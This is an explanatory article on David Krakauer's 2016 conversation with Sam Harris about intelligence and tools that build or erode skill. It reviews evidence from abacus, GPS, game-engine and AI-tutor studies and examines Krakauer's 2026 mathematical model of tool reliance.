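# David Krakauer and Sam Harris on intelligence, cognitive artifacts and AI risk

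## What Krakauer and Harris said in July 2016

David Krakauer is a mathematical biologist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. Sam Harris is a neuroscientist, philosopher and author who hosts an interview podcast. In July 2016 Krakauer appeared on the podcast episode "Complexity & Stupidity". Much of their conversation was about cognitive artifacts, which are human-made objects or systems, such as numerals, maps and calculators, that help people remember, search or calculate. Krakauer said that some of these tools leave their users with a lasting skill, while others do the work for them and leave them no better off, and perhaps worse off, once the tool is gone. He considered the spread of tools that replace skill more pressing than the prospect of a hostile artificial intelligence (AI).

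A group that included Nobel laureates in physics and economics founded the Santa Fe Institute in the mid-1980s. Its researchers study complex systems, by which Krakauer means networks whose parts adapt, such as a brain, an economy, a society or the internet. Physicists can describe the solar system with a few equations, but nobody has done that for a brain. The institute exists to find out whether any general principles hold across complex systems. It has no departments or tenure. Krakauer became its president on August 1, 2015, less than a year before he spoke to Harris. He studies how intelligence evolved, which partly explains his impatience with definitions of intelligence that fit only humans.

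Harris's page for the episode, *Complexity & Stupidity* (2016), lists it as episode 40 and dates it July 11, 2016. A notice from the Santa Fe Institute gives the same date and a length of 104 minutes. Podcast feeds show July 12, and the transcript that Harris (2016) posted under the same title is dated November 13, 2016, but July 11 is the date to use for the episode. The podcast was then called *Waking Up*; Harris later renamed it *Making Sense* and reprinted this conversation as a chapter in a book of selected conversations, also called *Making Sense* (Harris, 2020). The reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2020) mentions "many small amendments and clarifications" across the book, and Kirkus Reviews calls the selection "lightly edited". Neither description suggests that much later commentary was added, but an amended text is a poor record of what two people said four years earlier, so the 2016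 transcript is the better source.

### Information, complexity, intelligence, stupidity

Harris spent the first part of the conversation asking for definitions. Krakauer began by warning that words like "information" and "energy" have both technical and everyday meanings, and that people often quarrel because one is doing mathematics and the other is using a metaphor.

Information, in the technical sense, is "the reduction of uncertainty". Krakauer credited the idea to Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, and explained it with a car journey. A driver who turns at random may eventually reach an address across town, but one with directions gets there quickly, and the difference is a measure of the information in the directions. Shannon's unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so a driver who learns which of eight roads to take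 gains three bits. On this definition, people gain information when they open their eyes each morning, because they learn something about the room.

That was Krakauer's answer to "The Empty Brain", an essay in the magazine *Aeon* in which the psychologist Robert Epstein argued that brains do not process information. Krakauer agreed that a brain is not a computer of the familiar kind, because it rewires itself and keeps working after damage that would stop a laptop. But he told Harris that Epstein had mistaken a mathematical term for a figure of speech, and that engineers who build cochlear implants rely on the mathematics.

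Krakauer treats complexity as roughly the length of the description a thing needs. A cube can be described by the length of a side. A gas in a room also has a short description, since the average speed of its particles covers most of what anyone would want to know. A mouse takes a very long time to describe. Complex things therefore fall between the perfectly regular and the perfectly random.

Harris pointed out that a truly random string of digits has no short description, because the only way to convey it is to read it out. Krakauer agreed and said he meant a description of the process that generates the pattern. Tossing a coin is easy to describe, even though a record of a thousand tosses is not. Without this correction, a page of random digits would count as more complex than a mouse.

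Krakauer defined intelligence and stupidity together, using a Rubik's cube as he had a year earlier in an interview with Nautilus, *Ingenious* (2015). The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, and only one of them is solved. The baseline is chance performance. Someone who tried positions at random, one a second, would need on average about 4.3 × 10^19 seconds, roughly 100 times the age of the universe (about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds).

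Now suppose that someone keeps turning one face of the cube. Four quarter turns bring the face back to where it started, so this player cycles through the same four positions and never finishes unless one of them happens to be the solved position. The random player would eventually solve the cube. Turning one face forever is therefore worse than chance, and Krakauer calls it stupid. A practiced player shows intelligence by knowing rules that solve the cube from any starting position in 20 minutes or less.

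For Krakauer, stupidity is more than a lack of intelligence. It requires a rule and a person who follows it "with alacrity and enthusiasm". In the 2015 interview he had distinguished it from ignorance, a shortage of data that more data will cure. When someone is following a stupid rule, more data either doesn't help or makes matters worse. His example was the astronomer Percival Lowell, who took the lines he saw on Mars for an alien irrigation system and grew surer of it the more lines he saw.

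The definition applies to an octopus as readily as to a person, and it makes intelligence measurable in principle, as a ratio of two solving times. But it is harder to apply to most problems that people care about, such as running a school or choosing a career. Everybody agrees on what counts as a move and what counts as solved for the cube, but these problems have no agreed list of moves to pick from at random, and without one, "better than chance" has no definite value.

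### The argument over IQ

Most people, Krakauer went on, believe that a person is born with a certain amount of intelligence and that learning only piles knowledge on top of it. "I think that's rubbish," he said. Harris stopped him. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, and psychologists use the letter *g*, for general intelligence, for whatever the tests have in common. Surely Krakauer did not deny that people differ in *g*, and that the differences need not come from what they have learned? Krakauer did dispute it. Asked whether IQ was useless even for human beings, he replied, "More or less." (To Nautilus he had said that judging a mind by its IQ was like judging a Picasso by its price.)

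Krakauer offered two reasons. First, Mozart's feats of memory and pitch, which look like a gift, came after his father had drilled him from a very early age. Second, he said, IQ tests seem mainly to measure working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind and do something with them. Psychologists once thought people could hold at most about 10 or 11 digits in mind, but with practice and clever encoding some have reached 300. If IQ is mostly working memory, and working memory improves with practice, then so does IQ.

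The digit result is real, but the inference from it is weak. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon describe reading random digits, one per second, to a college student with an ordinary memory. Over about 230 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and stored groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. He had learned a method for remembering digits, but his working memory had not otherwise changed.

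Broader training programs have a similar limitation. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016). Trainees improved on tasks close to the ones they had practiced, but they showed no convincing gain on tests of reasoning over comparison groups who had spent the time on another activity.

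Krakauer's premise that education makes people smarter has much better support. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Some of the data came from countries that had raised the school-leaving age, which helps to rule out the explanation that cleverer children stay in school longer. But the evidence consists of IQ scores, and Krakauer finds IQ more or less useless, so he cannot rely on it very heavily.

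Harris objected that training and innate differences can both be real: "plasticity and trainability ride atop innate variation". Two people may both improve with practice and still differ before and after. Krakauer replied, "That's exactly right," then argued only that nobody knows how much of the starting material people share. Researchers knew more than that by then, and their findings support Harris on this point. In *Genetics and intelligence differences* (2015), a review of twin and genetic studies, Robert Plomin and Ian Deary estimated that the share of variation in test scores that is associated with genetic differences is about 20 percent in infancy and perhaps 80 percent in later adulthood. These figures describe differences within the populations studied, and schooling could still raise everyone's scores.

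Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Krakauer defines intelligence one problem at a time, so anyone who learns the rules of the cube has by definition become more intelligent at the cube, whereas *g* is a claim about what happens across problems. The cube example is consistent with the idea that some people learn rules of every sort faster than others. Krakauer seemed to accept that idea at the end of the episode, when Harris made him name the smartest person in history. He chose the mathematician John von Neumann, whose breadth and depth across mathematics, physics, computing and social science he called almost unique.

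The argument about tools depends only on the weaker claim that what people learn changes how well they think, not on the strong claim about IQ. Harris never contested that weaker claim. He observed that if minds are trainable, a great deal depends on the culture that trains them.

### Tools that teach and tools that replace

Krakauer credited the term "cognitive artifact" to the design researcher Donald Norman in *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), an essay he wrote for Nautilus two months after the podcast. Norman (1991), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, had used the term for devices that keep, display or work on information so as to represent something. Norman was interested in design, and on his account such a device improves performance by changing the task, not the person. Someone with a checklist, for example, reads what they would otherwise have to remember. Krakauer also asked what happens to the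 person using the tool, and he sorted tools accordingly.

Capability is how well a person does a task with a tool, and competence is how well they do it once the tool is taken away. Any useful tool raises capability. What Krakauer calls a complementary artifact also raises competence, because the user gains a skill that remains without it, whereas a competitive artifact leaves competence unchanged or lowers it.

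Krakauer's first example of a complementary artifact was the system of numerals that began in India and reached Europe through the Arab world. Each digit's place gives its value, so a person can multiply 12 by 4 by multiplying 10 and 2 separately, then adding 40 and 8. Someone who has learned this on paper can soon do it in their head. This method does not work with XII times IV because the symbols do not line up in columns. Krakauer presented Europe's 1,500 years with Roman numerals as an example of stupidity across a whole culture, and said that for much of their history Europeans could not multiply or divide. That is an overstatement, because Roman and medieval clerks calculated with counters on a board and used the numerals to record the results.

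Krakauer's next example was the abacus, of which the counting board is one kind. He said expert users no longer need the object because they can picture one and move imaginary beads. As they improve, the work shifts from language areas of the brain to visual and spatial ones. He also used maps as an example. A city map may hold the work of many people over centuries, and someone who studies it closely can memorize the whole layout, including streets they have never walked. Harris asked whether language belonged on the list. "Absolutely," said Krakauer, but he treats number as separate from language, arguing that people and other primates represent number with parts of the brain that do not handle words.

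He contrasted these with the calculator. "My phone and I together are really smart," he told Harris, but without the phone he is no better at arithmetic than before, and probably worse, since he has forgotten how to do long division. He put AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten one of the world's best players a few months earlier, in the same class. Krakauer said that it replaces human reasoning about the game because even its designers cannot see how it works. Another favorite example of his was the car, since a driver who loses it is no better at getting around than before, and is less fit. Harris extended this example to a future in which self-driving cars are so much safer than human drivers that hardly anyone can still drive.

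The car is a poor example of a cognitive artifact, since it moves people but doesn't help them remember, search or calculate. Krakauer's claim about the map holds if the user studies it, but a tourist who checks the map at every corner and then puts it away may learn very little. Similarly, a student who uses a calculator to check sums done by hand may lose nothing. In 2016 Krakauer spoke as though objects divide into two kinds, but his own examples suggest that the same object can be of either kind, depending on how it is used.

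Krakauer also denied that he was telling anyone what to do. "I'm simply pointing out there is a difference," he said, and added that the question is whether people can count on competitive artifacts always being there. Harris soon objected that most people want to keep their abilities, and that if a technology is wearing those abilities down without their noticing, they will want to know and may want to change course. Krakauer agreed that some ways of doing things are better than others, and said that nobody should go back to programming with punch cards.

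Krakauer worried less about a power cut than about how losing one skill affects others. He argued that learning the abacus improves language and geometry as well as arithmetic, and that eating with chopsticks gives a dexterity that is useful elsewhere. Giving up maps therefore harms more than a person's ability to cross town, and he said "it makes you worse in many ways". He said the habit of thinking about paths through real space also helps people think about paths from one idea to another. He mentioned that Einstein and the architect Frank Lloyd Wright had both traced their later intuitions to playing with wooden cubes as children. Harris gave the example of teaching cursive handwriting, which he understood to help children learn to read, though he said he was not close to the research.

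If Krakauer is right about this, competitive artifacts do far more harm than they appear to. But this is his boldest claim about tools and the one he supported least. Two famous men's recollections of their toys cannot establish it. The claim also depends on transfer, the spread of benefit from a practiced task to an unpracticed one, which the memory-training studies have mostly failed to find. Schooling does seem to produce some transfer, so the idea is not hopeless. Krakauer himself said the debate should focus on this question, because he did not have an answer.

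### Recommender systems and free choice

Later in the conversation, Krakauer applied the same worry to choices. Netflix recommends what to watch based on what he has watched, and Amazon shows him what people like him have read. He pictured a person's options as a space with a certain volume, and said that such systems shrink the volume though they are presented as enlarging it. He could always refuse a suggestion, he said, but refusing gets harder. The next step might be an app that takes a person's income, address and political history and names the candidate to vote for, or one that reads vital signs and orders dinner. He predicted that over the coming decade people would hand over more and more decisions this way, until they had only "a tiny particle of freedom" left.

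Harris holds that free will is an incoherent idea, but he set that argument aside and still disagreed with Krakauer. He said the systems narrow the field to offer "choices that we prefer to randomness". Twenty years earlier, he said, customers wandered the aisles of a video store and picked a film because the box caught their eye, with little to help them find the right one among thousands. He did see "a major liability" of another kind, which is that people who follow only those they already agree with end up in channels whose walls keep getting higher, cut off intellectually and ethically from everyone else.

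Krakauer gave clothes as an example. He said Western men could in theory wear anything, yet nearly all wear trousers and a shirt, in a few colors and fabrics that suit the manufacturers. If reasoning became as uniform, he said, people would become "a clone species". Harris cheerfully admitted that he wore what amounted to a uniform to avoid thinking about clothes, but he did not accept that film recommendations were the same sort of thing.

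Harris compared the recommender with the old video store, and on that comparison the recommender is better. Krakauer compared it with what the same technology could do if its owners did not profit from making their customers predictable. He said he had no nostalgia for the old stores, most of which he thought terrible, and that Amazon was "a godsend" for readers in remote places.

Harris's reply drew on Krakauer's own test of intelligence, which is beating randomness, though neither of them remarked on it. A viewer with a good recommender finds a film worth watching faster than chance would allow, so by the standard Krakauer applied to the Rubik's cube, the viewer and recommender together are behaving intelligently. To object, Krakauer has to argue from competence, and say that a viewer who always takes the suggestion slowly loses the ability to choose without it. He made that argument in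 his essay for Nautilus that September, writing that recommender systems sap "our ability to explore options and exercise judgment". He gave no evidence for it there, and on the podcast he and Harris did not discuss what evidence would settle the matter before Harris noticed the time and asked about extraterrestrial life.

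## What experiments have shown about tools and lasting skill

Researchers can test Krakauer's distinction directly. They give people a task without the tool, let them use the tool for a while, then take it away and set the task again. If the users improve more than similar people who spent the time some other way, they have gained a skill that they keep without the tool. The comparison group matters because people may improve anyway. Children, for example, get better at arithmetic every year, whatever tools their teachers use.

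A tool can keep a beginner from learning a skill or weaken a skill someone already has. Krakauer's remark that phone users forget long division is about losing an old skill, but nearly all the experiments are about beginners, and few follow participants for longer than a school year.

### The abacus

The abacus has the best evidence of any tool on Krakauer's complementary list. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format*, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) followed 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, at a charitable school in Vadodara, India. They randomly assigned about half to three extra hours a week of abacus lessons, which started with the physical device and moved on to calculating with an imagined one. The other children spent the same three hours on conventional mathematics. All the children took tests before the lessons and at the end of each of the next three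 school years.

After three years, the abacus group was ahead by 0.60 standard deviations on an arithmetic test (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89), so the average abacus pupil scored above roughly 73 percent of the comparison group. The gaps were only 0.24 and 0.13 on two standardized mathematics tests, which have fewer arithmetic problems. The researchers tested skill with a physical abacus separately, so the arithmetic result is a fair measure of competence.

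Krakauer also said on the podcast that abacus skill spreads to language and geometry. The trial gives that claim little support. Barner and colleagues tested mental rotation, reasoning about abstract patterns, and working memory for words and locations, and found no consistent advantage for the abacus group on any of them. Mental rotation is one of the first places to look for a wider benefit from years of moving imaginary beads, but the difference there was −0.06. School grades, including those in English, did not change much either. The claim could still be true, because none of these measures directly tests geometry or language skill.

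The arithmetic gains were also uneven. Children who began with above-average memory for locations improved much more than the comparison group, while those who began below average improved only about as much as that group.

A shorter trial in the United States was less encouraging. In *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (2017), Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues randomly assigned first- and second-grade classes in a public school to their usual mathematics lessons or to a timetable with abacus lessons in three of the five weekly periods. They collected data from 164 children. After a year, the abacus classes had no advantage in arithmetic, reasoning or spatial memory, and there was only weak evidence of one in understanding place value. Many of the children had barely learned to use the abacus, and only 21 percent of the first graders could accurately read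 a multi-digit number on one. The researchers concluded that the abacus was as good as other teaching methods but "not a tool for making children 'smarter.'"

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026), which sets out a mathematical model of tool use, cites both trials and describes the transfer from abacus training to working memory as "bounded". Even that overstates the result, since neither trial found a reliable, lasting gain in working memory. There is better evidence for Krakauer's other claim about the abacus, that experts calculate with a picture and not with words. Untrained adults calculate much worse while talking. Talking disrupts abacus experts much less, but they calculate badly if they have to do something else with their hands.

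### Maps and satellite navigation

Krakauer's 2026 paper treats satellite navigation (GPS) as the clearest case of a competitive artifact and the map as its opposite. The main study behind this claim is Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). They recruited 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated from interviews how many hours each had spent using GPS. The drivers then had to find objects in virtual mazes without any navigation aid, so the test measured their competence.

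Drivers who had used GPS for more hours noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps of one maze, and relied less on knowing where things were relative to one another. The significant correlations were weak, from about −0.20 to −0.26, so GPS hours accounted for at most 7 percent of the variation between drivers on any measure. Six of the eleven measures had no significant relationship with GPS hours.

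About three years later, 13 of the 50 were retested. Those who had used GPS most in between had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one maze test and −0.52 on map drawing. This is the only one of these navigation studies that tested the same people twice, years apart, so it comes closest to testing whether people lose a skill. But with 13 people, the estimates are very imprecise. The confidence interval for the larger correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the effect could be anywhere from severe to trivial.

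The researchers also did not assign drivers to use GPS or avoid it, so perhaps people who navigate badly use it more. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But in this study, people's ratings did not match their ability. The ratings had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the final test. The ratings therefore cannot rule out that weaker navigators had turned to GPS.

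*How is GPS used?*, an article on navigation systems and spatial ability, lists several other studies that also found that people who depend more on GPS are worse at learning the layout of new places or imagining a scene from another viewpoint. The association is probably real, but the studies don't establish whether relying on GPS weakens spatial ability or people with weaker spatial ability rely more on GPS. Krakauer calls the GPS evidence "strong", but "suggestive" would be fairer.

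Experiments that assign people to different aids avoid this problem, though they measure something narrower. In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based Mobile Navigation System*, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk to a series of destinations with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after an experimenter had shown them the route. The GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also made larger errors in judging directions and drew less accurate sketch maps than the people who had been shown the route. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported the researchers' explanations, which included the small screen, unfamiliarity with the device, and staring down at it instead of looking around. Screens are now bigger and nearly everyone is familiar with GPS, so only the last explanation is likely to apply as strongly today.

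Ishikawa later compared navigation aids that differed in how much planning they left to the user. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, he and Takahashi report that people whose device showed them a route simply followed it, and recognized fewer scenes afterwards than people using a paper map with no route marked. This supports Krakauer's contrast between GPS and maps, but it also suggests that a map with the route drawn in might be no better than GPS. Both experiments tested what people remembered of a particular walk, not whether months of GPS use make anyone worse at finding their way in general.

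### Go and chess engines

In 2016 Krakauer told Harris that AlphaGo replaces human reasoning about Go rather than augmenting it. Professional players have since had years to study such programs, and because they play tournaments without them, their tournament games are a natural test of competence.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to judge how good each move was. The quality of human moves rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these novel moves became more likely to be good.

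The evidence lacks a comparison group, because the programs became available to the whole profession at about the same time. Some of the improvement may also come from players memorizing the openings that programs favor. Even so, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine had simply taken over the thinking, since even a memorized opening is something a player has learned and can use without the computer.

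In a small chess experiment, described in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for patterns of play that did not appear in human games. They tested four top grandmasters on positions that illustrated these patterns, showed them the moves AlphaZero would choose, then tested them again on different positions. All four scored higher on the second test. With only four participants and no comparison group, the experiment cannot show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from warming up. But the grandmasters had not seen the positions in either test, and they worked without the program's help.

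By 2026 Krakauer had changed his account of game engines. In his July paper he allowed that a chess computer can act either as a coach or as the player. In November he and Christopher Kempes, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) that chess engines "have become coaches rather than replacements", and that working with them had improved grandmasters' play. They did not mention his earlier remark about AlphaGo and cited no experiments, but the evidence from Go and chess mostly supports them.

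The change affects the original argument, which rested partly on AlphaGo's opacity. Game engines are still largely opaque, but players learned from them anyway by comparing the engine's move with their own and trying to work out why the engine's was better.

### Language models

A language model can write an essay, solve an equation or write a program for a student who is supposed to be learning how. The best-known study of how this affects students is one of the least informative about skill. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no aid, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session most of them could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

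In a fourth session, which had only 18 participants, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was still lower than that of practiced unaided writers. But the researchers had not tested everyone's unaided writing at the start, and weak connectivity is not the same as poor writing. People also remember less of an essay they did not compose. The study is stronger evidence that ChatGPT users did less of the work than that they lost any ability to do it.

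Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a much stronger test, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics in one of three ways and then took an exam without aid. One group had an ordinary chat assistant built on GPT-4. Another had the same model, prompted with teachers' notes on common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had only their textbooks and notes.

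During practice, students with the ordinary assistant scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and students with the hint-giving one scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, however, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint-giving one did about as well as that group. The ordinary assistant therefore raised capability and lowered competence, as Krakauer says competitive artifacts do.

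Adults learning a new programming tool show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an AI chat assistant that could produce the full correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Because none of them had used Trio before, comparing the two groups' scores is enough to show which group learned more.

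The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (0.74 standard deviations). The paper and Anthropic, the AI company whose research program supported the trial, both give the gap as 17 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

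Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done with the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
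| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33 percent on the quiz, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69 percent, roughly what developers scored without AI. The loss is concentrated among those who let the assistant do the work. But these groups are tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked good questions may have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month.

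In an early pilot for this trial, about 35 percent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

Krakauer describes this research as an analysis of roughly 400,000 coding sessions that separates a "delegation pattern" from a "learning pattern". He appears to have merged two works. His reference list gives the title of Anthropic's page about the trial with 52 developers, but that page does not mention 400,000 sessions. The figure comes from a different Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined records of people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. That study measured whether sessions succeeded, but did not test whether people learned anything.

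The mistake makes the evidence look far larger than it is. Krakauer describes a pattern of delegation that was fast and produced few errors, which matches the four developers in the top row of the table. He also says that people who delegated this way had the least independent understanding, but the people who kept asking the assistant to find or check for errors scored lower.

Two studies of AI tutors in real courses, both reported in 2026, found opposite effects. In October, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, based on a comparison of sections of the same course. Final grades often include coursework as well as exams, so they are a rough measure of competence. In June, Google DeepMind reported a randomized trial in Sierra Leone in which eight weeks with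 its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. Teachers led the sessions in that trial, whereas university students with a tutor on their laptops mostly decide for themselves when to ask for help and how much. That may explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in country, age, subject and what the students would have had otherwise.

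### What separates good outcomes from bad

A tool's name is a surprisingly poor guide to how it affects learning. In Turkey, the same language model lowered students' exam scores when it gave answers and left them unchanged when it gave hints. Because students were assigned to a version at random, this is the best evidence that the way a tool gives help affects what its users learn. The coding trial supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because participants chose their own methods.

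In the successful cases, people still had to do part of the task themselves. Abacus pupils move the beads, map readers plan the route, and Go players have to choose a move before the engine's evaluation is of much use to them. Where skill suffered, the tool usually supplied the finished step. This explains the results better than opacity does, since players learned from opaque game engines, while the developers' skill suffered even though they could have read the code the assistant wrote.

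Users' prior knowledge probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most. The Go and chess players who learned from engines were professionals, who could see why a surprising move might be good. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people whom the company's model rated as novices at the task achieved verified success 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for those it rated intermediate or better. The assistant was available throughout those sessions, so the result shows that knowledge helps people use the tool but leaves open whether it also protects them from losing skill.

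An experiment could settle that by teaching one group the skill before giving them the tool, doing the reverse with another group, and testing both without the tool a year or two later. None of these studies did this, so they offer little basis for telling schools when to introduce AI.

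## Krakauer's 2026 model of how tools build or erode skill

The experiments are hard to compare partly because Krakauer had never said exactly what makes a tool complementary or competitive. The philosopher John Danaher complained about this in a September 2016 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He liked the distinction, which he had read about in Krakauer's Nautilus essay, and supplied his own definitions. He defined a complementary artifact as one that improves a person's performance and, once mastered, lets them do the task about as well with a mental equivalent. A competitive artifact, much as Krakauer had said, leaves them no better at the task, and possibly worse, once it is gone.

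Danaher doubted that two categories were enough and suspected that tools lie on a spectrum. He also thought Krakauer's complementary examples were all like training wheels, which a child uses to stop needing them. A notepad and pen are different because practice will never let him do without them. He thinks much better with them, but they don't do his thinking for him.

In his July 2026 paper, Krakauer calls a tool complementary when competence passes to the user and lasts after the tool is gone. A tool is competitive when users become more dependent on it the more they use it and their competence declines. A calculator that leaves its user's arithmetic unchanged counted as competitive in 2016 but fits neither definition now. Krakauer also rates tools' transparency from 0 to 1, meaning the fraction of a tool's working that a user can reconstruct mentally. Maps and abacuses are near 1, while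 GPS is low because it hides the calculation that turns positions into routes.

### The two equations

The model follows one person's competence, *c*, and reliance, *x*, over time. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliance is the probability that the person hands any given step of the task to the tool. The tool has an availability, *a*, and a transparency, *τ*, also between 0 and 1. (Krakauer writes competence as the Greek letter iota.)

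Rate of change of competence = *r*(1 − *x*)(*τ* − *c*) − *μxc*

Rate of change of reliance = *βaS*(1 − *x*) − (*α*(1 − *a*) + *ε*)*x*

The first equation subtracts forgetting from learning. People learn from the share of steps they do themselves, 1 − *x*, and learn more slowly as their competence approaches the ceiling *τ*. They forget in proportion to both the share they hand over, *x*, and their current competence. The constants *r* and *μ* set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

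In the second equation, *S* is close to 1 when competence is well below a threshold of 0.5 and close to 0 when competence is well above it. Reliance therefore grows at a speed set by *β* when the tool is available and the person is bad at the task. It fades at a speed set by *α* when the tool is unavailable, and also at a small constant rate *ε* even if the tool is always available.

Krakauer's baseline values are *r* = 1, *μ* = 1.2, *β* = 3, *α* = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *τ* = 1, so the tool is fully transparent. At availability 0.6, a person can settle at a competence of either 0.99 or 0.19. At 0.19, the switch is almost fully on (0.98), so reliance grows at a rate of 3 × 0.6 × 0.98 = 1.76 and fades at a rate of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. It settles at 1.76/(1.76 + 0.5), or 78 percent of steps. The person learns from the other 22 percent at a rate of about 0.18 and forgets at the same rate, so competence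 stays at 0.19. At 0.99, the switch is almost off and the person hands over only 1 percent of steps.

Between these two levels is a tipping point at 0.67. A person pushed a little below it relies on the tool more, practices less and slides down to 0.19, while a person a little above it climbs to 0.99. (The exact dividing line also depends on how much the person relies on the tool at the time.)

If availability rises past 0.87, the upper level disappears and even an expert's competence collapses to about 0.07. It recovers only once availability drops below 0.38. Mathematicians call this dependence on history hysteresis. Krakauer adds a version in which acquiring and maintaining skills takes effort. As the required effort rises, the collapse happens at lower availability, until the two levels merge into one that declines smoothly as the tool becomes more available.

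In the model, a well-trained person keeps their skill up to an availability of 0.87, but a complete beginner builds no lasting skill when availability is above 0.38. So if two people have the same access to the same calculator, the one who learned arithmetic first can stay skilled while the other never becomes skilled. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

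The evidence on calculators is awkward for Krakauer's model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' mathematical skills. Some of those studies let students use the calculator on the test, which measures capability rather than competence, but the results are still far from a collapse in skill. Krakauer could reply that availability (*a*) in those classrooms was below 0.38, but nobody can check this because he doesn't say how to convert hours of access into a value of *a*.

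His advice also conflicts with his own model. He says teachers can introduce transparent tools such as maps and abacuses early, because practice with them builds competence. But the 0.38 figure for beginners applies to a fully transparent tool. According to the equations, a beginner with a map at availability 0.6 ends up as dependent as one with a calculator.

### What remains when the tool is gone

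A separate formula calculates each tool's "retained gain", the share of its time saving that a thoroughly trained user keeps after losing the tool. Krakauer gives the map a transparency of 0.93 and says that its user has to internalize 120 "blocks" of information, out of the 1,000 that a person can learn.

1. The size of the map reduces the ceiling through what Krakauer calls a gate, 1/(1 + 120/1,000) = 0.893.
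2. The effective ceiling is 0.93 × 0.893 = 0.830.
3. Krakauer assumes that nothing transfers below a ceiling of 0.5, so the transferable fraction is (0.830 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.661.
4. The success rate is 0.10 for someone who never had the tool and 0.95 for someone using it. A former map user gets 0.10 + 0.661 × 0.85 = 0.662.
5. Time on the task is 20 divided by the success rate, which gives 200 unaided, 21.1 with the map and 30.2 for the former map user.
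6. The retained gain is (200 − 30.2)/(200 − 21.1), or about 0.95.

If a task is too big to hold in the head, the formula also scales down the transferable fraction. Krakauer's values for the other tools give these results:

| Tool | Effective ceiling | Time after losing it | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | 0.97 | 22.4 | 0.99 |
| Abacus, small task | 0.90 | 25.4 | 0.98 |
| Map | 0.83 | 30.2 | 0.95 |
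| Language model, output checked and reconstructed | 0.75 | 38.1 | 0.90 |
| Abacus, large task | 0.90 | 44.9 | 0.87 |
| GPS | 0.22 | 200 | 0 |
| Language model, output accepted uncritically | about 0 | 200 | 0 |

These numbers are less informative than they look. Krakauer gives the language model the same transparency, 0.90, in both rows. The rows differ because he says a user who checks the output has 200 blocks to internalize, while one who accepts it has 500 million, but he measured neither figure. GPS scores zero because he gave it a transparency of 0.25 and set the cutoff at 0.5. The cutoff matters a great deal, since a tool with an effective ceiling of 0.55 would retain about half its gain.

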